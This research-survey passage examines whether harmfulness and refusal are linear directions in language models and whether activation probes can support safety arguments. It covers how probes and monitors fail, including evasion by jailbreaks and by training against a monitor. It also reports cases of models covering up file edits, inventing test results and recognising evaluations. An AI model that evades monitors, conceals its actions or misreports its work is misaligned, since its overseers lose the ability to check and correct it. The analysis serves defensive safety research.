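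*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. When Nadaf fine-tuned the 14B Qwen model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the version framed as educational raised this to between 4.5% and 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. The best evidence for a common direction comes from advice datasets, which produce a stronger effect than insecure code but also resemble one another.

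### Routes that exist and routes that training favors

Convergence seems hard to reconcile with the hundreds of steering vectors that can produce one behavior, or with the harmful outputs that keep evading retrained probes. But a route can exist without ordinary training ever taking it. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is

m = 3a + b

where a and b are the strengths of two internal signals, both initially zero. Gradient descent changes each signal in proportion to its effect on m, so a grows three times as fast as b. If training stops when m reaches 10, it ends at (3, 1). Every run ends there, and the directions from separate runs have a cosine of 1. Yet (0, 10) gives the same m, and a researcher who searched for a vector orthogonal to the first axis would find it.

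Fine-tuning runs show which solution training tends to produce. They can arrive at the same direction each time even if many others would work, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't exclude solutions already found. Searches that do exclude known solutions, like those of Jacob G-W and of Bailey and colleagues, can show which others exist.

Several results suggest that training easily produces broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model learned general misalignment more easily than misbehavior confined to one subject. Zhang's group then varied the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, looking for a run in which the model learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest such gain in alignment was about 4 points out of 100.

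Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning to block the favored route. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. If another route had been equally easy to learn, fine-tuning should still have produced misalignment. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to imitate a bad adviser at all. A slower route could also have gone unnoticed. In the two-signal example, blocking a leaves only b, and m initially grows a tenth as fast.

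Removing the direction from a finished model eliminated nearly all the misalignment in the model Soligo and colleagues tested, about half in one of Drake and Eberstadt's (from 21% to 10%), and 36% of it in Nadaf's. The remainder could come from other routes or from incomplete removal. Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering against a favored direction during training therefore doesn't necessarily block it, and convergence under ordinary training doesn't predict where a model will end up when trained against a monitor.

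### What the fine-tunes have in common

All the cosines above compare models fine-tuned from the same weights. In the example, the coefficients 3 and 1 are fixed before fine-tuning begins. A model with different pretraining might have coefficients of 1 and 3, and its fine-tuning runs would then share a different direction. Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a misalignment direction into a model that shared only pretraining with the source model. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, which is weak transfer even with shared pretraining. Cosines can't show whether models with separate pretraining arrive at the same direction, because the axes of their activation spaces don't correspond.

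Apart from GPT-4o, the models in these comparisons of directions and heads are open ones with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the fine-tunes use LoRA, whose small updates limit how a model can change and so may make the results more similar across models. LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's study, which found the common toxic persona feature, trained all the weights, as Drake and Eberstadt note.

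## What the evidence means for the linear representation hypothesis

Anyone who looks for a harmful direction, in one model or across several fine-tuned copies, assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They argue that this literature has not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable. The strong version is that models represent all features as directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version is that models represent some features this way, which is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can say that the claim never covered the feature in the counterexample.

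For harm and refusal, it is more useful to separate four claims:

- A linear probe can read the concept from activations.
- Adding a vector to activations changes the concept in the output.
- Exactly one direction stands for the concept.
- Activations are sums of such directions.

Lee and colleagues add that any such claim must name a model, a layer, a dataset and a precisely defined feature. The definition of the feature can determine the result. They describe an experiment that used linear probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

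### What orthogonality means in the formal account

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are one such pair for gender, and "man" and "woman" are another. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because English and French each have words for "king" and "queen".

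The account covers the last step of the model's computation. The model has turned the text x into a vector λ(x), and it holds a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability of the next word is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

A concept can have two representations. The output representation is a vector γ̄ such that the difference between the vectors of any two words that differ only in that concept, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of γ̄. The input representation is a vector λ̄ that plays the same role for pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that γ̄ works as a linear probe and that λ̄ works as a steering vector, which makes the concept more likely without changing any causally separable concept.

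The two vectors can point in different directions. Suppose a vocabulary has four words with these output vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises the scores of both "queen" and "roi" relative to "king" by 1, so it changes the language as well as the gender. Adding (1, −1) raises "queen" relative to "king" by the same amount but doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king". The best steering vector for gender, (1, −1), is therefore 45 degrees from the best probe for gender, (1, 0).

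Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule that assigns a number to any two vectors and so defines the angle between them. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and theirs is

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

where Cov(γ) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the output vectors across the vocabulary. For the four words, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of the gender and language directions is 4 − 4 = 0, so they are orthogonal in this sense although the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. Multiplying the gender direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives (4, −4), which is the steering vector that leaves the language alone.

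The reverse case matters more for harm and refusal. The vector (0, 1) is orthogonal to the gender direction in the ordinary sense, but adding it to "queen" gives "roi", which changes the gender as well as the language. Ordinary orthogonality is therefore not evidence that two concepts are independent.

Training does not favor the ordinary angle. An invertible change of coordinates of the kind described earlier, applied to the output vectors and λ(x), changes the angles but leaves all the probabilities the same. It also preserves the linear structure. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

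Near-orthogonality under the causal inner product is also weak evidence. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B and found that most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and most of the exceptions made sense, such as pairs of languages. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues point out that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal, and that rescaling the space by its covariance can make them nearly orthogonal without any causal separability.

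These points are another reason not to rely on the low cosine similarity between Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions to show that the two do different things. The evidence for that comes from steering experiments.

The causal inner product can't simply replace the ordinary one in this research, because Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where most harmfulness and refusal directions come from. Their method also needs pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and harmfulness seems to have none either. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.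 But Lee and colleagues note that this theory also covers only the last layer.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalize the objection to cosines. Reading and steering directions respond differently to a change of coordinates, so comparing them requires an inner product, which the hypothesis does not supply. How serious this is depends on where the activations come from. Inside an attention block, the model's weights can change in ways that alter angles between the block's internal vectors without affecting any output. These changes do not alter the residual stream, so this particular objection does not undermine cosines measured there.

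The account also assumes one direction per concept. Park and colleagues require all of a concept's counterfactual differences to be positive multiples of a single vector, which makes the representation unique up to its length. A concept with two directions would have no linear representation in their sense, so it would not contradict their theorems. One of the 27 concepts, the relation between a thing and its parts, had no such representation, because its word pairs showed no common direction.

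### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts have a simple representation that no single direction can capture. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Tuesday and Sunday lie at equal angles on either side of Monday, so they have the same component along Monday's axis, and that axis cannot separate them. Any other axis can, but no single axis preserves the circular order, in which Sunday is as close to Monday as to Saturday.

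To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 and Llama 29. The researchers then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

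A group of several dimensions is not necessarily a single multi-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits in one of two ways:

- Its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might.
- Its parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog.

The circle of weekdays can't be split into two independent one-dimensional features, because the position along one axis limits the possible positions along the other. Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples, and they say they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. They also call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a plane. Their result refutes the claim that every feature has exactly one direction, but not the claim that models use linear subspaces.

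This definition can be used to test whether the five-dimensional concept cones for refusal are single features that need five dimensions or groups of one-dimensional features that all influence refusal. If they are groups, the strengths of the features should vary independently across ordinary harmful requests, or different requests should activate different features. Steering with random mixtures of the directions can't distinguish the two cases, because it imposes combinations that the model might never produce.

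### Reading harmfulness linearly

The claim that linear probes can detect harmfulness has the best support of the four, if it is limited to a particular model, layer and dataset. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 models with up to 24 billion parameters. In the safety-trained models, harmless, harmful and adversarial prompts formed clusters that a flat boundary could separate.

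In their most detailed results, abstracts of scientific papers from different fields became easier to separate towards the last layers, and larger models within a family separated them better. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, report that studies of sentiment, political perspective, refusal and other features usually find the best probes and steering vectors in middle layers. The theory covers only the last layer, and they consider it an open problem why linear structure is often clearest in the middle ones. A result about harmfulness at one layer is therefore a poor guide to other layers.

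Classes can also easily be linearly separable by accident when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as there are in Khindkar and Povarova's comparison of refusal categories. Saglam and colleagues excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason. In sets as small as those used to find most refusal directions, only accuracy on new prompts is evidence of linear structure, even when the original examples separate perfectly.

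Saglam and colleagues also tested whether the separation depended on specialist vocabulary. After they masked 10% of the keywords, computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable, but other pairs of fields stayed largely separable until they had masked 50% to 60%. The same test on harmful prompts would show how much a harmfulness direction depends on alarming words. Their safety filter is a small nonlinear network, so its 96.7% accuracy doesn't measure how well a linear probe would do.

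Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, studied how linear structure depends on the length of the activation vector. They trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with positive and negative emotions, and tested them on emotions absent from the training data. Probes were clearly more accurate on models whose activation vectors had more than 2,000 dimensions than on smaller models. In the last layer, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions. Teo and colleagues used emotion because the small models had no safety-trained counterparts, so these thresholds may not apply to harm. Models with longer activation vectors usually also have more parameters, which could explain the improvement.

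Their theory also suggests that linear separation can be an artifact of having many dimensions. They show that the ability of linear functions to fit random labels has an upper bound proportional to √(D/N), where D is the number of dimensions and N the number of examples. More dimensions can help a model represent a concept linearly, but they also make it easier for a probe to find a pattern that isn't there.

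Other findings weaken the case for the claim. Zhao and colleagues' detector missed many unfamiliar types of harm, and new activations evaded Bailey and colleagues' probes even after the probes were retrained. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The change mainly affects information relevant to the conversation. If representations of harmfulness change in the same way, a probe fitted to single requests could fail later in a dialogue, even though a linear probe fitted at that point would work.

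### Steering harmfulness and erasing it

Steering experiments support the second claim for refusal in many models. The support is less consistent for harmfulness, because Reblitz-Richardson's harmfulness direction changed Qwen2.5's judgments but failed a stricter test on Llama 3.1. The study of conversations also found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a dialogue.

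Under Park and colleagues' definition, a steering vector must change the target behavior while leaving separable concepts unchanged. Existing refusal directions only approximate this, since ablating them also lowered TruthfulQA scores.

Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector also supports two different claims. The vector's length affects the result when the researchers add it to activations, but only its direction matters when they ablate it. A vector could pass one test and fail the other, so passing both is stronger evidence than passing only one, but it doesn't establish that the two interventions act on the same representation.

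Ablation is a simple form of concept erasure, which tries to remove all information about a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that clean erasure of harmful concepts is possible in a linear setting but impossible in general. The linear result, which they take from earlier work, concerns edits of the form

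r(h) = Ph + b

where h is the activation, P a matrix and b a vector. After such an edit, no linear classifier can predict the label z better than a constant guess if and only if

P Cov(h, z) = 0

P must remove every direction along which the average activation differs between labels. For two labels, harmful and harmless, this is the difference-in-means direction.

The edited activation, which Yang and colleagues describe as independent of the label, is independent only in the linear sense. Suppose the harmful activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so they meet the linear condition without any edit. No linear classifier can separate them, but a nonlinear rule that checks whether the two numbers have the same sign identifies every harmful activation.

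Yang and colleagues' theorem about edits of any form is too strong as stated. They claim that every edit that leaves no information about the label distorts activations more than replacing them all with their average, which would destroy everything useful. In the example with four activations, setting the second number to zero leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often in both groups, so no information about harm remains. The first number is unchanged, and the average squared distortion is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every activation with the average.

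It is still plausible, as a weaker conclusion, that removing all information about harm will also remove useful information if the model uses the same features for harmful and harmless purposes. The amount lost depends on how much the features used for each purpose overlap. Yang and colleagues found that models edited with two existing methods remained vulnerable to several jailbreaks. They also plotted activations and saw a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but a boundary that looks curved in a few dimensions could be flat in the full space.

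As a remedy, they propose training models to name any unsafe concept before answering. They argue that this concentrates information about harm in a linear subspace, and report that it made erasure more effective against jailbreaks. If they are right, how linearly a model represents harm depends partly on its training, and a result for one model may not hold for the next version.

### Exactly one direction

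The evidence is strongest against the claim that a feature is represented by exactly one direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong hypothesis, which extends this kind of claim to all features, is "almost certainly false" for transformers, though many features are approximately linear. For refusal, the evidence against a single direction includes the representationally independent directions and the distinct directions for different reasons to refuse.

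The claim may still be true at some layers but not others. If several signals contribute to a shared decision, a single direction could describe the final decision to refuse well but not the signals that led to it.

The linear representation hypothesis may also fit some refusals better than others. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The main direction of variation accounted for a larger share of the variance in refusals of harmful requests, while mistaken refusals needed substantially more directions to reach 80% of their variance. Ablating a few directions may therefore miss part of what causes mistaken refusals, according to the paper. But activations also vary with topic, so mistaken refusals may have needed more directions because the requests were more diverse.

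### Activations as sums of directions

Almost no studies of harm and refusal test whether whole activations are sums of feature directions. Studies that use sparse autoencoders assume this when they break activations into features. Steering with one feature shows that the feature has an effect, but not that the rest of the activation is a sum of feature directions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the claim is also logically separate from linear reading. They write the activation as

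h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where aᵢ is the vector for feature i and zᵢ its strength. Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once. A nonlinear method can recover their strengths if the number of dimensions is of the order of k log(m/k). Linear probes need a number that grows roughly with k² instead of k, though about k² log m dimensions are enough. This supports the hypothesis in one respect, because the number of features that a model can store and read linearly grows exponentially with its dimensions. But activations can be exact sums of directions and still contain features that no linear probe can read accurately.

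The same analysis shows why the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose a model represents harm as (1, 0) and chemistry as (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. The probe (1, −1.33) gives a score of 1 for harm and 0 for chemistry, so it reads harm perfectly even in texts about chemistry. Yet this probe is 53 degrees from the harm vector. Garg and colleagues conclude that a feature's vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the probes for other features, but not to those features' vectors. A large angle between a harmfulness probe and a harmfulness steering vector is therefore not evidence that the model has two representations of harm.

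A direct test would be to predict one activation from three others. If harm adds the same vector in every context, then

h(harmful finance) ≈ h(harmless finance) + h(harmful chemistry) − h(harmless chemistry)

In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness directions differ between categories of harm, which suggests that this prediction would often be inaccurate. The activations could still be sums if each category had its own vector.

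### Is harmfulness a bundle of concepts?

Defenders of the hypothesis can use this last possibility to explain most of the counterevidence. They can argue that "harmfulness" is a label people apply to fraud, violence, dangerous chemistry and much else, and that a model may represent each of these with exactly one direction. Finding several harmfulness directions would then be compatible with the hypothesis, just as finding several directions for "sports" would be.

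Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the researcher described the concept differently from how the model represents it. The Othello experiment shows that this reply can be right, since linear probes seemed to fail until the researchers described the board the way the model represents it. But defenders can also use the reply to dismiss any evidence against the hypothesis. If a researcher finds two directions for fraud, a defender can divide fraud into investment scams and identity theft, and then divide those again if either turns out to have more than one direction.

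To make the reply testable, its defenders would have to commit themselves to a list of component concepts before seeing the activations, and agree not to subdivide it afterwards. They could then make these predictions:

- Directions estimated from different examples of one component should agree up to sampling error, even when the examples differ in wording and topic.
- A component should not have two representationally independent directions that both affect the model's response to it.
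- Ablating one component's direction should affect requests of that type much more than others.
- On new requests, a monitor with one probe per component should catch the harmful activations that a single harmfulness probe misses, at the same overall false-positive rate.

Existing results on the third prediction are mixed. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the features associated with harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell, but refusals of questions about the model itself did not. However, steering with Zhao and colleagues' direction for adult content changed Qwen2's judgment of hateful and violent requests as reliably as steering with the direction for hate and violence did. A large component shared by the two directions could explain this, but then harmfulness would be a concept in its own right as well as a bundle of narrower concepts.

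The subconcept study of 55 types of harm came closest to using a list of concepts fixed in advance. Its probes mostly shared one direction, which would be unexpected if the model represented each type as a separate concept, but the study used too few prompts per type to establish whether it does.

The independent refusal directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues would allow a more decisive test. Researchers could ablate each direction separately and record which requests the model stops refusing. If one direction mattered mainly for fraud and another mainly for violence, that would support the reply that harmfulness is a bundle of concepts. If both mattered for requests in every category on the list, the model would have more than one direction for the same concept, and dividing harmfulness into those categories would not save the claim that each concept has exactly one direction.

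## What a safety argument can rest on readings of activations

A developer could rely on a harmfulness probe without settling whether harmfulness is one concept or a bundle, provided that the probe flags harmful outputs. The strongest argument for doing so has two premises:

- **Necessity:** every harmful output requires some internal property H.
- **Detection:** the probe flags H whenever it is present.

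If both premises are true, the output is safe whenever the probe flags nothing. This would hold even for inputs nobody has tested, which measured recall cannot guarantee, however high it is.

The argument is valid only if H means the same thing in both premises, necessity (harmful output requires H) and detection (the probe detects H). If H means "whatever the later layers turn into harmful output", necessity is true by definition, but detecting H may require running those layers. If H means "a component along the probe's direction above the threshold", detection is true by definition, but necessity holds only if the model cannot produce harmful output without that component.

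The four kinds of multiplicity put different premises at risk:

| What there may be many of | Premise at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activations that lead to one output | Neither | The activations may all share H. |
| Directions that a probe can read | Detection | The probe may follow something that usually accompanies H, and miss H when it occurs alone. |
| Directions that steer the behavior | Necessity, at the steered layer | The behavior can start without the usual direction, though all routes may share a property later on. |
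| Independent mechanisms | Necessity | A mechanism that does not involve H can produce the output. |

Having several mechanisms is less of a problem if researchers know all of them. Researchers can then define H as at least one of the mechanisms being active, and the developer can train a probe for each. But H is then necessary for the harmful behavior only if the list of mechanisms is complete. Researchers could ablate every mechanism on the list and check whether harmful outputs stop, but that would test the list only for the prompts they tried.

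Necessity can also fail with only one mechanism, if H is the model's recognition of harm and the model answers without recognizing the harm. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, its probes can be no more accurate than the model's own belief.

In practice, each premise may be true of most cases but not all. Suppose 95% of harmful outputs involve H, and the probe flags 90% of those. Its recall is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Better training data could raise this to 95%, but no further, because the remaining 5% of harmful outputs don't involve H, which is what the probe detects.

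### How much silence lowers the risk

Let p be the share of requests that lead to harm, r the probe's recall and f its false-positive rate. If the probe flags nothing, the probability of harm is

P(harm | silence) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe misses 5 of them. It also doesn't flag 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless requests. When the probe doesn't flag a request, the probability that the request is harmful therefore falls from 1% to 5/9,806, or about 0.05%.

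If the probe's recall is zero for the cases that matter, all 100 harmful requests are among the 9,901 it doesn't flag, so the probability that an unflagged request is harmful is still about 1%. This is slightly higher than before the probe was applied, because the probe flagged 99 harmless requests and no harmful ones.

Many real situations probably lie between these extremes. The probe may have a recall of 95% on familiar harmful requests and zero on some other kind:

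| Share of harmful requests with zero recall | Overall recall | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.53% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.01% |

A test set of only familiar requests would give a recall of 95% in all four cases. The share in the first column can also change after the probe is deployed, because people who discover which requests it misses have a reason to send more of them. Even a small share matters if it includes the most dangerous requests, which the calculation doesn't reflect because it counts every harmful output equally.

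### Familiar inputs and costly evasion

A developer can drop the necessity premise and claim only that the probe catches a measured share of the harmful requests that users send. The number of internal routes then doesn't matter, as long as the test requests trigger those routes in the same proportions as requests in real use.

Such a claim requires a random sample of real traffic, labeled independently of the probe. If the probe catches all n harmful requests in the sample, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3/n of harmful requests in general. Catching all of 300 harmful requests is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 1%. The limit comes from solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 for the miss rate m, and it applies only while the traffic stays the same.

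Traffic often changes, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones, which are common in real use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes the information a probe can extract from whether a fixed alarm rule meets an operator's requirements. For four monitoring targets, factors such as calibration and transfer to new conditions changed the conclusion suggested by AUROC. Where an operator's data cannot support an alarm rule, the study recommends using measures such as restricting what an AI agent can access instead of the rule. Its public experiments used model-generated records, and it does not claim that any of the rules would work in deployment.

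Another argument is that even if people can evade the probe, doing so lowers the quality of the harmful output. Bailey and colleagues call the loss of performance they saw on SQL an "obfuscation tax". A small loss at each step can add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, so it completes about 60% of such tasks. If evading the probe lowers the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes about 35%.

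A safety argument that relies on a model performing worse when it evades a probe requires measuring that loss on a task like the harmful one. A model that writes worse SQL while evading the probe might still write a threatening letter just as well. The loss also depends on the method of evasion, and a better method might reduce it. If one method lowers performance by 20% and another by 5%, a developer who has tested only the first will overestimate the protection.

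### A late point that every route passes through

Different steering vectors can have similar effects by the end of a network, which suggests placing the probe late, after the routes have merged. No route can bypass a layer completely, because everything the later layers compute depends on the residual stream at the current and earlier tokens. But a safety argument also requires that all harmful routes share a property at the probed layer that a probe can detect.

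The evidence for a shared stage mostly concerns refusal. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, harmful generation was spread over more layers than refusal, so a layer where refusal is easy to detect may not be a good place to look for harmful generation.

Moving the probe to a later layer also has a drawback. The activation at the last layer directly determines the scores for the next token, so a probe there may detect little that wouldn't soon appear in the text. A single token such as "add" is rarely harmful in itself. The best layer would be late enough that the routes have merged, but early enough that the activations still contain information about what the model is going to do.

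Researchers could test a candidate layer by changing its activations so that the probe's reading matches its average in harmless cases, then checking whether harmful outputs stop, whichever jailbreak or fine-tuning caused them. As a control, they could make changes of the same size along random directions. If only the first change stops the harmful outputs, that would be evidence that the property the probe measures is necessary for harmful behavior through every route tested, which high recall alone can't show. An untested route might still produce harmful behavior without that property.

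### Probes combined with other safeguards

A probe can also be useful as one safeguard among several. How useful depends on whether the others catch what it misses, and on how the developer combines them. Suppose that a probe misses 5% of harmful requests, a text classifier misses 10%, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the two possible rules give very different results:

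| Rule for blocking a request | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard flags it | 0.5% | 1.99% |
| Both safeguards flag it | 14.5% | 0.01% |

If the classifier also misses every request that the probe misses, 5% get through under the first rule instead of 0.5%. Such overlap is a realistic concern. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and guard models (language models that screen text), describes a shared blind spot. It concludes that activation scores track how risky a text seems overall instead of whether it breaks a particular rule in its context. A text classifier with the same weakness would add little to the probe.

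Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a deployed system that combines a probe with a second language model. Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model, but Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards. To prevent cyberattacks, the probe screens all of Fable's traffic and passes on whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The second language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account.

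The second model runs only on what the probe flags, so the system's recall cannot exceed the probe's. But the probe only has to recognize a subject, which is easier than detecting harm because requests with good and bad intentions can share a subject. Several representations of harmful intent would therefore matter less here than several representations of the subject. Anthropic can also set a low threshold, since a false alarm at this stage only triggers an extra run of the second model. Anthropic describes getting past the whole set of safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

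### Training against a monitor

All of these arguments assume that the model stays the same after the developer tests the probe. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that models trained against a monitor learned to evade some monitors but not others.

Training differs from hostile inputs because it changes the model's weights. Suppose a model replies harmfully exactly when the first number of its activation is positive, and the probe flags those activations. Then no input can produce a harmful reply without being flagged. But training could change the later layers so that they respond to the second number instead. The probe would still read the first number correctly but could miss every harmful reply, even on ordinary requests.

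Developers have more control over training than over what users send. They can keep the probe's scores out of the training signal, which removes the model's direct incentive to evade the probe. But Gupta and Jenner point out that the incentive could return indirectly, for example if developers retrain the model on problematic outputs that the probe found. After such training, fewer alarms could mean either that the model behaves better or that the probe no longer works. To tell which, developers would need to find harmful outputs by some other method and check whether the probe still flags them.

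Gupta and Jenner describe their work as a stress test, not a realistic assessment of ordinary training. It shows that models can learn to evade some monitors, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so without a deliberate incentive.

### How developers use the readings

The probes used to monitor Gemini and Fable target misuse. When Anthropic assesses whether a model itself has dangerous tendencies, it uses activation readings mainly to interpret behavior, not to certify that the model is safe. The possibility that many representations produce the same behavior is less of a problem for this use. If researchers find a representation of concealment while a model hides what it did, that finding can still be true even if concealment has other possible representations. Those other representations matter when researchers find nothing, because they may have missed one.

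In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" such methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later published one of them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In this method, one language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

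The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that these descriptions suggested Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this in its text. Someone reading only the text would therefore have underestimated how often the model might be behaving well because it suspected a test.

However, the descriptions may be false. Training does not explicitly reward the first model for faithful explanations, and a false statement could help the second model reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

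Anthropic used similar readings to interpret misbehavior in later models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the evidence, which it called tidying up. Representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the written description of the activation was "cleanup to avoid detection". The model's text and actions allowed an innocent explanation, but the readings made it less plausible. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them.

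An investigator based on Claude searched for differences between Mythos 5.1's text and the descriptions of its activations. In one example, Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new version of a game's computer opponent had won in test runs. It had no way to run the game, and the descriptions indicated that it was making up the results. Anthropic judged that the findings resembled those for earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment.

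Behavioral monitoring had already flagged the transcripts in this analysis, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The analysis can help explain known problems, but it provides little evidence about transcripts that looked normal or about the version that Anthropic released.

Overall, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.1 to be low, partly because it considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. To support this claim, the card discusses how often the model completed harmful side tasks without a text monitor noticing. Anthropic had recently raised its rating from "very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and the absence of worrying activations was not enough to prevent the change.

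The same card includes an assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR relied on benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, background information on earlier models and its own tests, in which it could see the model's written reasoning. It does not list activation readings among its sources, though it also used one source it could not disclose. The assessment was about what the model can do, and successful performance is more direct evidence of that than an activation is.

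Activation readings may become more important as behavioral tests become harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic uses interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

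### Why researchers disagree about the readings

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says his team at Anthropic now works more on monitoring activations because he is concerned that text will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings suggest that activation monitors are needed but don't show that they work, and Lindsey says they need to be improved and evaluated as well as deployed.

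*Telling FIBS* goes further and recommends probes for any deployment of potentially risky models, such as those with strong hacking abilities. Its probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only a model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. They also worked better on more capable models and did not need the model's written reasoning. This recommendation does not depend on the necessity premise, because a probe that catches some sabotage other monitors miss can be worth its low cost even if it misses some too.

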